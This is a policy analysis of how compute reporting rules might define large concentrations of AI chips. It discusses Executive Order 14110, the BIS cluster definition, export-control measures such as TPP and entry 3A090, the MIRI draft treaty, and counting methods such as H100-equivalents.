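# Defining "large concentrations" of advanced AI hardware for compute reporting requirements

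## What a hardware reporting rule asks for, and why it needs an exact line

A compute reporting requirement is a legal duty to tell a government or international body about the computing power someone holds or uses for AI. Some requirements apply to developers who have trained, or plan to train, a model using more than a set amount of computation. A hardware rule instead requires anyone who holds a large enough concentration of AI chips to report that it exists, and usually where it is and how powerful it is, regardless of what the chips are being used for.

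An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for or well suited to the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Developers of the largest models use many thousands of them at once. A cluster is a set of machines networked so that they can work on one task. A stockpile is all the chips one owner holds, including those not yet installed. A data centre is the building or campus that supplies computers with power, cooling and network links. It may house one cluster, several, or part of one, and the hardware inside may belong to one owner or dozens. "Concentration" is the general word for any cluster, stockpile or data centre that a rule might cover.

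The terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. A company might have 30,000 chips in each of two buildings and another 20,000 in a warehouse. Its stockpile is 80,000 chips. It has one cluster of 60,000 if the rule treats the link between the buildings as good enough, and two clusters of 30,000 if not. With a threshold of 50,000 chips, the company would have to report if the rule measured stockpiles or counted the two buildings as one cluster, but not if it counted them as separate clusters.

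Hardware rules also measure a different quantity from model rules. Model rules count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication, to measure the work done in a training run. Hardware rules use operations per second (OP/s or FLOP/s) to measure capacity, the rate at which the hardware can work. One H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, a thousand H100s do about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and 100,000 do the same amount in one day. Both training runs count equally toward a threshold in FLOP, but the second owner's hardware counts a hundred times as much toward a threshold in operations per second.

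*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for regulating AI through compute. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need facilities that draw a lot of power, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and operations can be counted, unlike a model's capabilities. Even if developers already report their models, hardware reports can give an agency earlier notice. The cluster has to exist before the model does, so a report on it can reach the agency before the training run begins.

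### Executive Order 14110 and the BIS proposal

The main official attempt so far is the US Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 dealt with models and hardware in separate clauses (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of "dual-use foundation models" (large, general models that could perform well at tasks dangerous to national security) had to report on their training, their safety tests and the protection of their model weights, which are a model's numerical parameters. Companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models.

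Biden's order set interim conditions and left the Secretary of Commerce to define the detailed ones and keep them up to date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys the defence industry for the Commerce Department, took on the work. BIS sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a standing rule, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would require quarterly notifications. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) kept most of the order's definition of a cluster and changed the rest.

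| Element | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | no condition |
| Connection | "transitively connected" | "transitively connected" |
| Network speed | "over 100 Gbit/s" | "greater than 300 Gbit/s" |
| Capacity | "theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10^20" operations per second | "theoretical maximum greater than 10^20" operations per second |
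| Use | "for training AI" | "for AI training" |
| Sparsity | no mention | "without sparsity" |
| Multiply-accumulate | no mention | counts as two operations |

Machines are "transitively connected" if a chain of links joins them. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A and C are transitively connected even if no cable runs directly between them. The network speeds are in billions of bits per second. The "theoretical maximum" is the speed the hardware would reach with every circuit busy. Owners can calculate it from the manufacturer's specifications, though real workloads never quite reach it. Sparsity is a feature that lets some chips skip certain zero values, and it doubles their advertised speed. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds a third. BIS followed industry convention and counted it as two operations. An owner who counted it as one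 would report half the capacity.

10^20 operations per second is roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Neither document explains where the number comes from. The order's threshold for models was 10^26 operations, which a cluster exactly at the hardware threshold could perform in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, at full theoretical speed, and in 29 days at 40 per cent of that speed. The hardware threshold therefore covered owners who could train a reportable model within weeks, whether or not its drafters intended that.

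The order used the same definition for a second purpose. Biden told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Under the interim test, a model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the definition. The test did not cover a foreign customer who spread the same work over several smaller clusters.

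BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the proposed rule's thresholds for models and clusters. It expected the survey to take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It promised to treat their answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which also gave it the authority to conduct the survey.

Under the proposal, BIS would send a company questions after its first notification. These had to address activities related to dual-use foundation models, ownership and protection of model weights, results of safety tests, and other information bearing on model safety or national security. The list did not separately include a cluster's location and computing power, even though the order expressly required them. BIS could still have asked for them because the list was open-ended, but a firm that owned a vast cluster and trained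 no models would have had to answer questions designed for model developers.

This was never tested, because the U.S. Department of Commerce rule was still only a proposal in mid-November 2024 and President Donald Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order still showed that compute reporting is administratively workable, but grants that nobody has tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies had reason to mislead. For hardware, even the claim that reporting is workable seems too strong. BIS addressed its 2024 survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. The list would have left out owners of large clusters who were doing neither, and those are the owners for whom a separate hardware clause matters.

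### What the reports are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the exercise as a study of the industrial base. In its notice, BIS said the government needed to know how many American companies were developing dual-use foundation models, planned to, or had the "computing hardware necessary" to do so, so that it could judge whether to stimulate development. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez likewise described the proposal as part of BIS's long history of defence-industry surveys.

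The reporting rule mixes two purposes that call for different thresholds. If the aim is to learn who could train a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability), a high threshold on a single well-connected cluster makes sense, because scattered or poorly linked chips are much less useful for one enormous training run. If the aim is to assess an industry, a threshold that at most 15 companies exceed covers only the top of it. It would miss a firm renting 5,000 chips to defence contractors, and even one with 90,000 H100s in a single cluster. An industrial survey would do better with a lower threshold that counts everything an owner holds. However, BIS's stated question was narrower than the health of the whole industry, and the high threshold was defensible for that question.

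Verifying limits on AI development is harder. If states agreed to cap the size of training runs, or to stop them, inspectors would worry most about hidden capacity. They would have to count chips still in boxes, which an owner could install later, and small clusters, which someone could join together. One international proposal that Ansari reviews, a "Global Compute Pause Button", would combine limits on FLOP with registries of chips. Such a registry would track individual chips, or at least quite small groups of them, so a threshold as high as 10^20 operations per second would not suit it. It would also need some check on what owners declare. Ansari finds that the United States, the EU and the UK have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, without an independent technical means of confirming them.

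Electricity planning depends on megawatts, and the type of chip hardly matters. For permitting purposes, a July 2025 White House executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defined a data centre project as one requiring more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. Broadband Breakfast, in *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), reported on a bill with a 50-megawatt threshold for yearly environmental reports, and on another that would have state regulators consider charging data centres above 100 megawatts for the grid upgrades they need. None of these thresholds would count a warehouse full of uninstalled chips, which is not a problem for grid operators because those chips draw no power.

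### The law in December 2026

The United States has no general federal requirement in force to report AI chips or clusters. The closest rule is an export control, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It aims to stop companies based in China and other restricted countries from using data centres abroad to rent chips they may not freely buy. It also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had never enforced.

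According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that provides restricted companies with more than 12,000,000 of Total Processing Performance (TPP). A chip's TPP, the measure used in export controls, is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, less than a hundredth of the capacity at which Biden's order required a report. BIS wants to restrict the running of advanced models as well as their training, and the threshold is a poor test of who could train a frontier model quickly, since 758 H100s would need more than four years to do 10^26 operations even at full theoretical speed. It measures the computing power supplied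 to restricted companies, whatever the size of the site, so a huge data centre that rents Chinese firms only a few hundred H100s stays below it.

The rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if someone files reports. Lawyers disagree about who must file them. Morrison Foerster puts the duty on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it on the American recipients, who would report monthly. On either reading, the reports are a condition of shipping chips to these five countries, so they would not produce a list of the large clusters inside the United States.

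Among pending proposals, Malaysia's comes closest to requiring data centres to report the chips themselves. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister said on November 12 that the government was considering such a law. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), data centres would disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processors (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) that they import, but only for GPUs subject to US export controls. The digital ministry expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Malaysia's law would rely on US regulations to define which chips count, so its scope would change whenever Washington revised them.

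Congress is focusing on models and exports. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would require companies that train frontier models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The article's description of the Act includes no duty for owners of hardware. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill.

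The EU's AI Act applies its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to models rather than hardware. Developers of models above it take on extra duties to assess risks and report serious incidents. In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Those are the instruments in Ansari's comparison of compute thresholds, which does not cover China. It does not establish whether China requires its data centres to declare their chips, or whether any European energy or telecoms law imposes such a requirement.

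### Why "large" is not enough

A legislator could require owners of large AI clusters to report them without defining "large". One argument for this is that owners can work out how to stay below a precise threshold, while a vague standard gives them no exact figure to aim for. Lawyers will help them do so. Morrison Foerster advised data centre operators with several sites to consider whether the new export rule would add those sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

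A rule without an exact line is also hard to enforce. American courts expect an agency to give fair notice of what a rule requires before punishing violations, and a company with 40,000 chips could argue in good faith that "large" meant its competitor's 200,000. The request for information must also display a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. BIS acknowledged in its 2024 notice that, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody faces a penalty for ignoring a federal request that lacks one.

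The agency also has to be able to prove a breach. The cluster definition helps by using "theoretical maximum" capacity, which an official can calculate from a list of purchases and the manufacturer's specifications without entering the building. If the threshold were based on the speed that owners achieve in practice, the agency would need logs that only the owner has.

The least obvious reason for an exact line is that owners' figures need to be comparable. Freshfields' *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024) summarised the BIS threshold for clients as 10^20 operations "with sparsity", where BIS had written "without", and left out "per second". The first error halves the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold, so an owner of 60,000 would have had to report under the summary but not under the rule. The second changes the threshold from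 a rate to a total number of operations, which a single H100 can complete in about 28 hours. If specialists can misread the definition, two owners left to choose their own method are likely to report figures that can't be meaningfully added together.

Drafters have mostly settled on using an ordinary word in the main text and defining it with a number that officials can change. BIS defined a "large-scale computing cluster" as one that meets the technical thresholds, so "large-scale" had no other meaning. The 2026 export rule uses "significant" the same way.

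A definition has to specify which chips count, what unit to measure them in, when to group them together, what number triggers a report, and who must file it. The American attempt was precise about the unit and the number, but it barely specified the chips, referring to "machines" and capacity "for training AI" without naming a type of processor. The BIS proposal also dropped the condition that grouped machines be in a single datacenter, which Biden's order had set less than a year earlier. The proposal required reports from American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, and from anyone located in the United States, if they were "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. That works well enough when one firm owns, houses and uses the chips, but often three firms divide those roles. Colocation operators, who provide the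 building and the power for other people's machines, may have little idea who is ultimately using the computing capacity, as the analyst Royce Tan of MBSB Research pointed out in remarks published by The Straits Times.

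## Which chips count as advanced AI hardware

The American cluster definition could leave the type of processor unspecified without much harm, because an owner would need millions of ordinary server processors to reach its threshold of 10^20 operations per second. If the threshold were a few dozen H100s, the type would matter a great deal, because whether animation studios and internet cafés had to report would depend on how the rule treated gaming cards.

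Drafters can identify advanced AI chips by purpose, speed, manufacturing process, or inclusion on a published list. The table gives data for some chips that are hard to classify. Their scores are in total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in export controls, and are calculated from the makers' published specifications.

| Chip | Main purpose | TPP | Share of an H100 | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
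| Nvidia H100 (2022) | AI in data centres | 15,824 | 1 | 4 nm class |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | AI and scientific computing in data centres | 4,992 | 0.32 | 7 nm |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (2022) | gaming | 5,285 | 0.33 | 4 nm class |
| Groq LPU (2020) | running AI models, not training them | 6,000 | 0.38 | 14 nm |
| Laptop processor with a typical AI module | general use | 320 for the module | 0.02 | varies |

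A broken H100 has the same entries as a working one, which causes a problem of its own.

### Purpose

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AI chips by purpose, as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations", whether for training models or running them. The treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people and put most AI chips under international monitoring.

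That wording covers the A100 and the Groq chip. The gaming card and the laptop processor are less clear, since neither is primarily for AI but the definition gives GPUs and NPUs as examples. It also says it may include hardware with another original purpose if people can effectively repurpose it. A gaming card is a GPU, and people use gaming cards for AI. An NPU, or neural processing unit, is usually a module inside a laptop or phone processor rather than a separate chip. The examples therefore include much of what "primarily" would exclude. A bracketed note in the draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex.

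Inspecting a chip would not always settle whether it counts as advanced AI hardware. Nvidia uses the same underlying chip design in the RTX 4090, which it sells to gamers, and in the L40S, which it sells to data centres. The two products differ in memory, cooling, settings and marketing, all of which the manufacturer controls.

President Biden's order used a narrower purpose test, counting only computing capacity "for training AI." A company with a data center full of Groq chips, which are designed to run models rather than train them, could have argued that it had no training capacity to report. That gap is acceptable if the government only wants to know who could train a frontier model, but not if it also worries about someone running thousands of copies of a dangerous one.

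### Performance

US export controls rely mainly on speed. The list of controlled goods has an entry for advanced chips, numbered 3A090, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out its full text. The entry applies to graphics processors, tensor processors, neural processors, reprogrammable chips and several other types, so a manufacturer gains nothing by giving its product a new category name. The formula is:

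TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, and the factor of 2 counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in the larger input to the multiplication. Manufacturers' advertised speeds normally include the factor of 2 already, so the calculation for an H100 is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

Multiplying speed by bit length puts different precisions on one scale. In the entry's example, a chip reaches a score of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts. Speeds that depend on sparsity don't count. The scores of all the processing units on one chip are added.

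Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that calculate) with non-planar transistors count towards the area. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the silicon, and all leading processes now use them. Memory dies don't count, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's performance density by adding memory. An H100 has about 814 square millimetres of logic and a performance density of 19.4, while an A100 has 826 square millimetres and a performance density of 6.0.

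| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

These are the levels in the February 2025 text. The remote-access rule of November 2026 still uses entry 3A090, apart from a paragraph on memory, to identify the chips it covers. Neither National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) nor Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports any change to the levels.

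The October 2023 rule, Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the original criteria and introduced density. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, density replaced interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. Under the earlier criteria, Nvidia could sell China the A800, an A100 with slower links. The density criterion also covers designs split into smaller chips to stay below the TPP threshold. If a manufacturer cut the A100's design into two chips, each with half the area and a TPP of 2,496, neither would reach 4,800, but both would keep the density of 6.0 and fall under paragraph a.2.

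The A100 exceeds the 4,800 TPP line by only 4 per cent. The Groq chip is well above the line, and the laptop's AI module is far below the lowest level. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores higher than the A100, an older data-centre chip, so any TPP line that covers the A100 also covers the RTX 4090.

BIS addresses this with a purpose test. Paragraphs a and b do not apply to chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. The RTX 4080, the next card down from the 4090, has a TPP of about 3,100 and is dense enough to meet paragraph a.2, but it is exempt because Nvidia sells it for gaming. The 4090 remains controlled, though gaming chips at its level may qualify for licence exceptions.

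A reporting rule should not automatically copy this exemption. An exporter can say which market it sells to, but a reporting rule has to cover what the owner has assembled. Someone who put 10,000 RTX 4080s in a data centre would have about 31 million TPP, equivalent to nearly 2,000 H100s, and none of it would count under the export definition. The obvious fix is to drop the exemption for cards installed in a data centre.

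TPP also doesn't measure memory speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory delivers data over 40 per cent faster, which matters a great deal when running large models. Nvidia's H20, designed for China under the 2023 rule, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below the control levels, yet its memory is faster than the original H100's. The US government had to impose a separate licence requirement on it in April 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on sales to China for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

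Chips too weak to count individually can still matter in large numbers. Ansari points out that export controls assume someone can stop a restricted buyer from combining many lower-performance chips, but do not provide a way to do it. Ten or eleven chips with a TPP of 1,500 have the same nominal performance as one H100, yet all of them fall outside entry 3A090. This gap matters less when the threshold is high, since it would take over a million of these chips to reach the one in Biden's order, but only 169 to reach a threshold of 16 H100s.

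### Manufacturing process

Besides AI chips, Scher and colleagues define a wider class of "advanced computer chips", made on processes "at least as advanced as the 28 nanometer process node". A process node is a generation of chip-making technology. Smaller nanometre numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area, although the numbers no longer match any particular dimension.

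Every chip in the table almost certainly qualifies. So do the processors in most recent phones, and many in televisions and cars, because 28-nanometre production dates from about 2011. This criterion would be far too broad to determine who must report, but the draft uses it only as an outer boundary and treats AI chips as a subset. A chip made on an older process therefore can't be an AI chip under the draft, whatever its purpose. Excluding older chips loses very little, because even Google's first TPU, from 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip, and about 21 of them would equal one H100.

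The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a narrower process test for factories that make and package chips to other companies' designs. These factories have a chip's layout but may not know how the customer will use it. Under BIS's 2025 text, they must presume that a logic chip made at "16/14 nanometers" or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption with a datasheet from an approved or authorised designer, or with an attestation from the chip's manufacturer or an approved packaging company that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in most AI accelerators, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

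Transistor counts are a rough guide to AI performance. The A100 has about 54 billion and the RTX 4090 about 76 billion, so the presumption applies to both until the designer supplies its figures. But Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion, more than an H100's 80 billion. The Groq chip has about 27 billion, so a factory could clear it by counting transistors even though its TPP of 6,000 is well above the control level. These mistakes are tolerable in a presumption because the designer's datasheet can correct them, but not in a reporting rule that used transistor count alone.

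The November 2026 rule puts more weight on who the designer is. If the designer is based in or owned from a country of concern or one of the five newly controlled countries, the factory can no longer overcome the presumption by attesting to the finished chip's transistor count. According to National Law Review, the designer must then generally be approved or authorised. Holland & Knight warn that the rule will also disrupt designers with headquarters in Israel, who can't qualify as "authorized" and must already have "approved" status to avoid the new licence requirement. Owners of finished chips need a process test much less, since they usually have a product name and a specification, and may not know which process the factory used.

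### A published list

The simplest wording for an owner would be a list of chips, such as the H100, H200, and A100. There is a precedent in arms control. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the individual ships each navy had to scrap.

Battleships could be listed by name because they took years to build and their names were well known. A chip manufacturer can release several versions of one design in a year, and a 2022 list that named the A100 would have needed an amendment to cover the A800. Companies that design chips for their own data centres may never give them a public product name. Under a list alone, the A100 and the Groq chip count only if an official remembered to add them, and the RTX 4090 counts only if an official decided that it should. Because the list doesn't give reasons for these decisions, it doesn't help officials decide whether the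 next chip counts.

US rules have named chips mainly as examples. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set numerical limits in January 2026 and named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within them. Its guidance from May 2025 came closest to control by name, though it too named chips as examples of a wider class. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that using advanced Chinese chips, "including Huawei's Ascend ICs", risked violating export rules.

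A list of chip names works well as a supplement to a performance test. The monthly reports under the November 2026 rule must give each chip's product name, stock number, TPP and quantity, according to National Law Review. An agency could use that information to publish a table of known chips and their scores, and say that an unlisted chip counts if it meets the performance test. Most owners would only have to look up their chips, and the test would still cover chips released after the table was published.

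### Counting whatever could be used for AI

The MIRI authors concede that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other chips. Their answer is to avoid relying on one. They add up the computing capacity of a whole group of chips, expressed as a number of H100s, and require monitoring if the group is above the threshold and its chips "could be configured for training or running AIs". The threshold in their draft is 16 H100s' worth of capacity. It can also be met through memory, at 1,280 gigabytes, which is what 16 H100s have between them. (The draft gives the speed of 16 H100s as 15,824 trillion operations per second. The number is the same as one H100's TPP only because 16 chips and 16 bits happen to match.)

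This handles the gaming card better than any of the single-chip tests. An RTX 4090 counts as a third of an H100 regardless of its intended use, so 100 of them match about 33 H100s in peak 16-bit speed. Training usually keeps running totals at 32-bit precision, which halves the card's speed and makes 100 cards equivalent to about 17 H100s. The cards also have less memory than H100s and slower links between them.

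Even so, very low thresholds cover a lot of gaming hardware. Measured by TPP, 48 RTX 4090s are enough to exceed 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues defend their threshold partly by arguing that ordinary people won't break the rules by accident, because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, but 48 RTX 4090s cost about $77,000 at their launch price. Few people have that many at home, but an esports venue, a rendering company or a university department might. A rule at this level would need either an exemption for such places or a regulator prepared to deal with them.

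Counting gaming cards is less of a problem at higher thresholds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so that compliance checks would not intrude on smaller activities. To match the peak speed of 3,000 H100s, someone would need about 9,000 RTX 4090s and would have to make them work together. That is hard to do by accident, so a rule could count gaming cards without burdening gamers.

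Laptops are a harder case for the aggregate approach. A module that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the minimum Microsoft set in 2024 for its Copilot+ laptops, has a TPP of 320. The modules in 800 such laptops would together exceed the TPP of 16 H100s. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are physically in the same place, so on a literal reading an office with 800 of these laptops would have to move them into a monitored facility, which nobody intends. Any rule with a threshold this low needs a minimum TPP per chip as well as a total, even though a minimum would again let large numbers of weak chips escape the rule. A minimum of 1,000 TPP would exclude the laptop module but still cover the A100, the RTX 4090 and the Groq chip.

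The aggregate test also does not remove the need to define a single AI chip, because the same draft requires governments to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of "AI chips" and wait for approval, with no minimum quantity. Someone would have to decide whether the sale of one graphics card counts. A rule that only requires owners to report large concentrations could avoid this if all its duties depend on the total.

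### Broken and retired chips

None of these tests excludes a chip that has stopped working. A broken A100 was still designed for AI and made on a 7-nanometre process, and it would still be on a list. Its TPP is also unchanged, because the formula uses the theoretical peak in the manufacturer's specification. Unless the rule specifies when a chip stops counting, an owner could reasonably argue that a broken one counts or that it doesn't.

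Scher and colleagues have the strictest rule. Broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned AI chips continue to count as working ones until the treaty's technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. Owners may not destroy them without oversight, or salvage and resell their parts without permission. The treaty tries to stop secret training, and an owner who could remove chips from the record by calling them broken could move working ones to an undeclared site. Broken chips can also often be repaired, because the fault may be in a power supply or a circuit board that a technician can replace.

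Supervised destruction would be excessive for a national reporting rule, which only requires owners to provide information. Counting some dead chips would do little harm, since a company just above the threshold might file a report it could otherwise have skipped. It would be enough to count each chip until the owner has a record that it was destroyed, returned to the manufacturer or sold, and to let owners list faulty chips separately in the report. Surplus chips need more care than broken ones because they still work. A company that replaces 20,000 A100s will probably sell them, and at 0.32 of an H100 each, they are equivalent to more than 6,000 H100s. The record of sale should name the buyer, who may now have a concentration to report.

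## Counting chips and measuring operations per second

Suppose a company replaces 20,000 A100s with 8,000 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack-sized system that went on sale in 2025. It would have 60 per cent fewer chips but more than three times the combined peak speed at 16-bit precision. The company would no longer have to report under a threshold of 10,000 chips, but it would have to start under a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which counts each chip according to its speed relative to an H100. A threshold in operations per second would have the same effect, provided the rule specifies how to count an operation.

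### Chip counts

A chip count is the easiest of the three units to check because most of the evidence already exists. Sellers issue invoices, customs offices record imports, and manufacturers put serial numbers on their products. Serial numbers let an agency detect when two owners report the same chip, or when nobody reports a chip that left the factory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on a chip register. Within 120 days, governments would list the location, type, quantity and network links of the chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors could then compare a sample of the racks with the list.

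Outsiders can already trace most chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

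Knowing who owns the chips doesn't establish which buildings they are in. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers facilities with only 15 per cent of the chips. An agency that could demand invoices and addresses should be able to locate a good deal more. But even an exact count of the missing chips would leave their capacity uncertain, because models differ in speed. At 16-bit precision, a million A100s have the same peak speed as about 320,000 H100s, and a million GB300 GPUs have the same peak speed as about 2.5 million H100s.

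Chips with the same name can also differ in speed, which a chip count doesn't capture. The most common H100, the SXM version, does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while the plug-in card version does about 756 trillion.

It isn't always obvious what counts as one chip. Each GPU in a GB300 rack contains two large pieces of silicon in a single package, and Nvidia counts the package as one GPU. In 2025 Nvidia announced a later rack as the NVL144, after its 144 pieces of silicon, but by early 2026 it was calling the same rack NVL72, after its 72 packages. An owner with 100 of those racks could have reported 14,400 chips under the first convention and 7,200 under the second. A rule that counts chips therefore has to define a chip, for example as one packaged processor, and use that definition consistently.

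### Export limits in chips and in TPP

American officials had to choose between counting chips and adding up the chips' performance when they wrote the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule exempted 18 allied destinations from most restrictions and shut out countries under a US arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Most other countries faced a cap on the computing power they could import.

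Officials set that cap in total processing performance (TPP) to account for differences between chips, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. A capped country could receive 790 million TPP through 2027, which Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies put at nearly 50,000 H100s. A GB300 GPU scores about 60,000 TPP, so the same cap would have allowed about 13,000 of them. A cap of 50,000 chips would have let a country buy 50,000 GB300 GPUs, which have the combined TPP of about 190,000 H100s.

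Public descriptions of the rule still tended to use chip numbers. Khaleej Times gave the limit for companies with a special national authorisation as roughly 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. Buyers of small quantities, up to the equivalent of some 1,700 H100s, needed only to notify the government. If the 320,000 figure also refers to H100s, the two limits correspond to about 5.1 billion and 27 million TPP. A company that took the higher figure literally and bought 320,000 faster GPUs would then have exceeded its limit.

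The cap also didn't measure how much hardware a country would end up with. Small orders didn't count towards it, gaming GPUs had their own exceptions, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could qualify for an authorisation that fully exempted them. A reporting rule with the same exclusions would give the government an incomplete total, even if each chip were scored carefully.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, and formally did so in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, the rescission also removed the exception for small orders. No national cap replaced the old ones. The relevant total is now the remote-access rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP for restricted companies.

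That limit is about 758 H100s but only 200 GB300 GPUs, which fit in three racks. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the technical parameters for controlled chips did not change, so exporters can keep using the scores they have already calculated.

TPP also has no time element. On its face, the new threshold covers a data centre that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company for a weekend, but not one that rents the same company 700 for a whole year. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep restricted companies away from large clusters, but the threshold is a poor measure of how much computation they buy over a year. A reporting threshold for hardware has the same limitation, but it matters less because an owner normally has the chips all year.

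### H100-equivalents

An owner converts a mixed collection into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's score by the H100's and adding up the results. Scher and colleagues use this unit partly because it gives readers a sense of scale that "253,184 TPP" does not, and they call the H100 a "precedented measuring stick". To check an owner's figure, an agency needs a reliable chip count and reliable specifications for each type of chip.

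The draft defines an H100-equivalent in two ways, as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or as a TPP of 15,824. These are the same for an H100, and they also agree for most older AI chips, because manufacturers usually doubled the speed each time they halved the precision, which leaves the TPP unchanged.

16-bit speed and TPP no longer give the same count for the GB300. Its GPUs are six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16 bits, rather than the usual four, so each counts as about 2.5 H100s by 16-bit speed and about 3.8 by TPP. A company with 8,000 of these GPUs has about 20,000 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and about 30,000 by TPP. If the threshold were 25,000, the company could read the definition as covering it or not.

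A drafter has to choose one definition. The 16-bit definition is simple, but it would give a score of zero to a chip built only for 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. TPP covers such a chip, and manufacturers already calculate it for export purposes. However, a chip's TPP rises when the manufacturer adds very fast low-precision arithmetic, even if the owner never uses it. That seems the lesser problem for a reporting rule, since a high score only leads to some paperwork.

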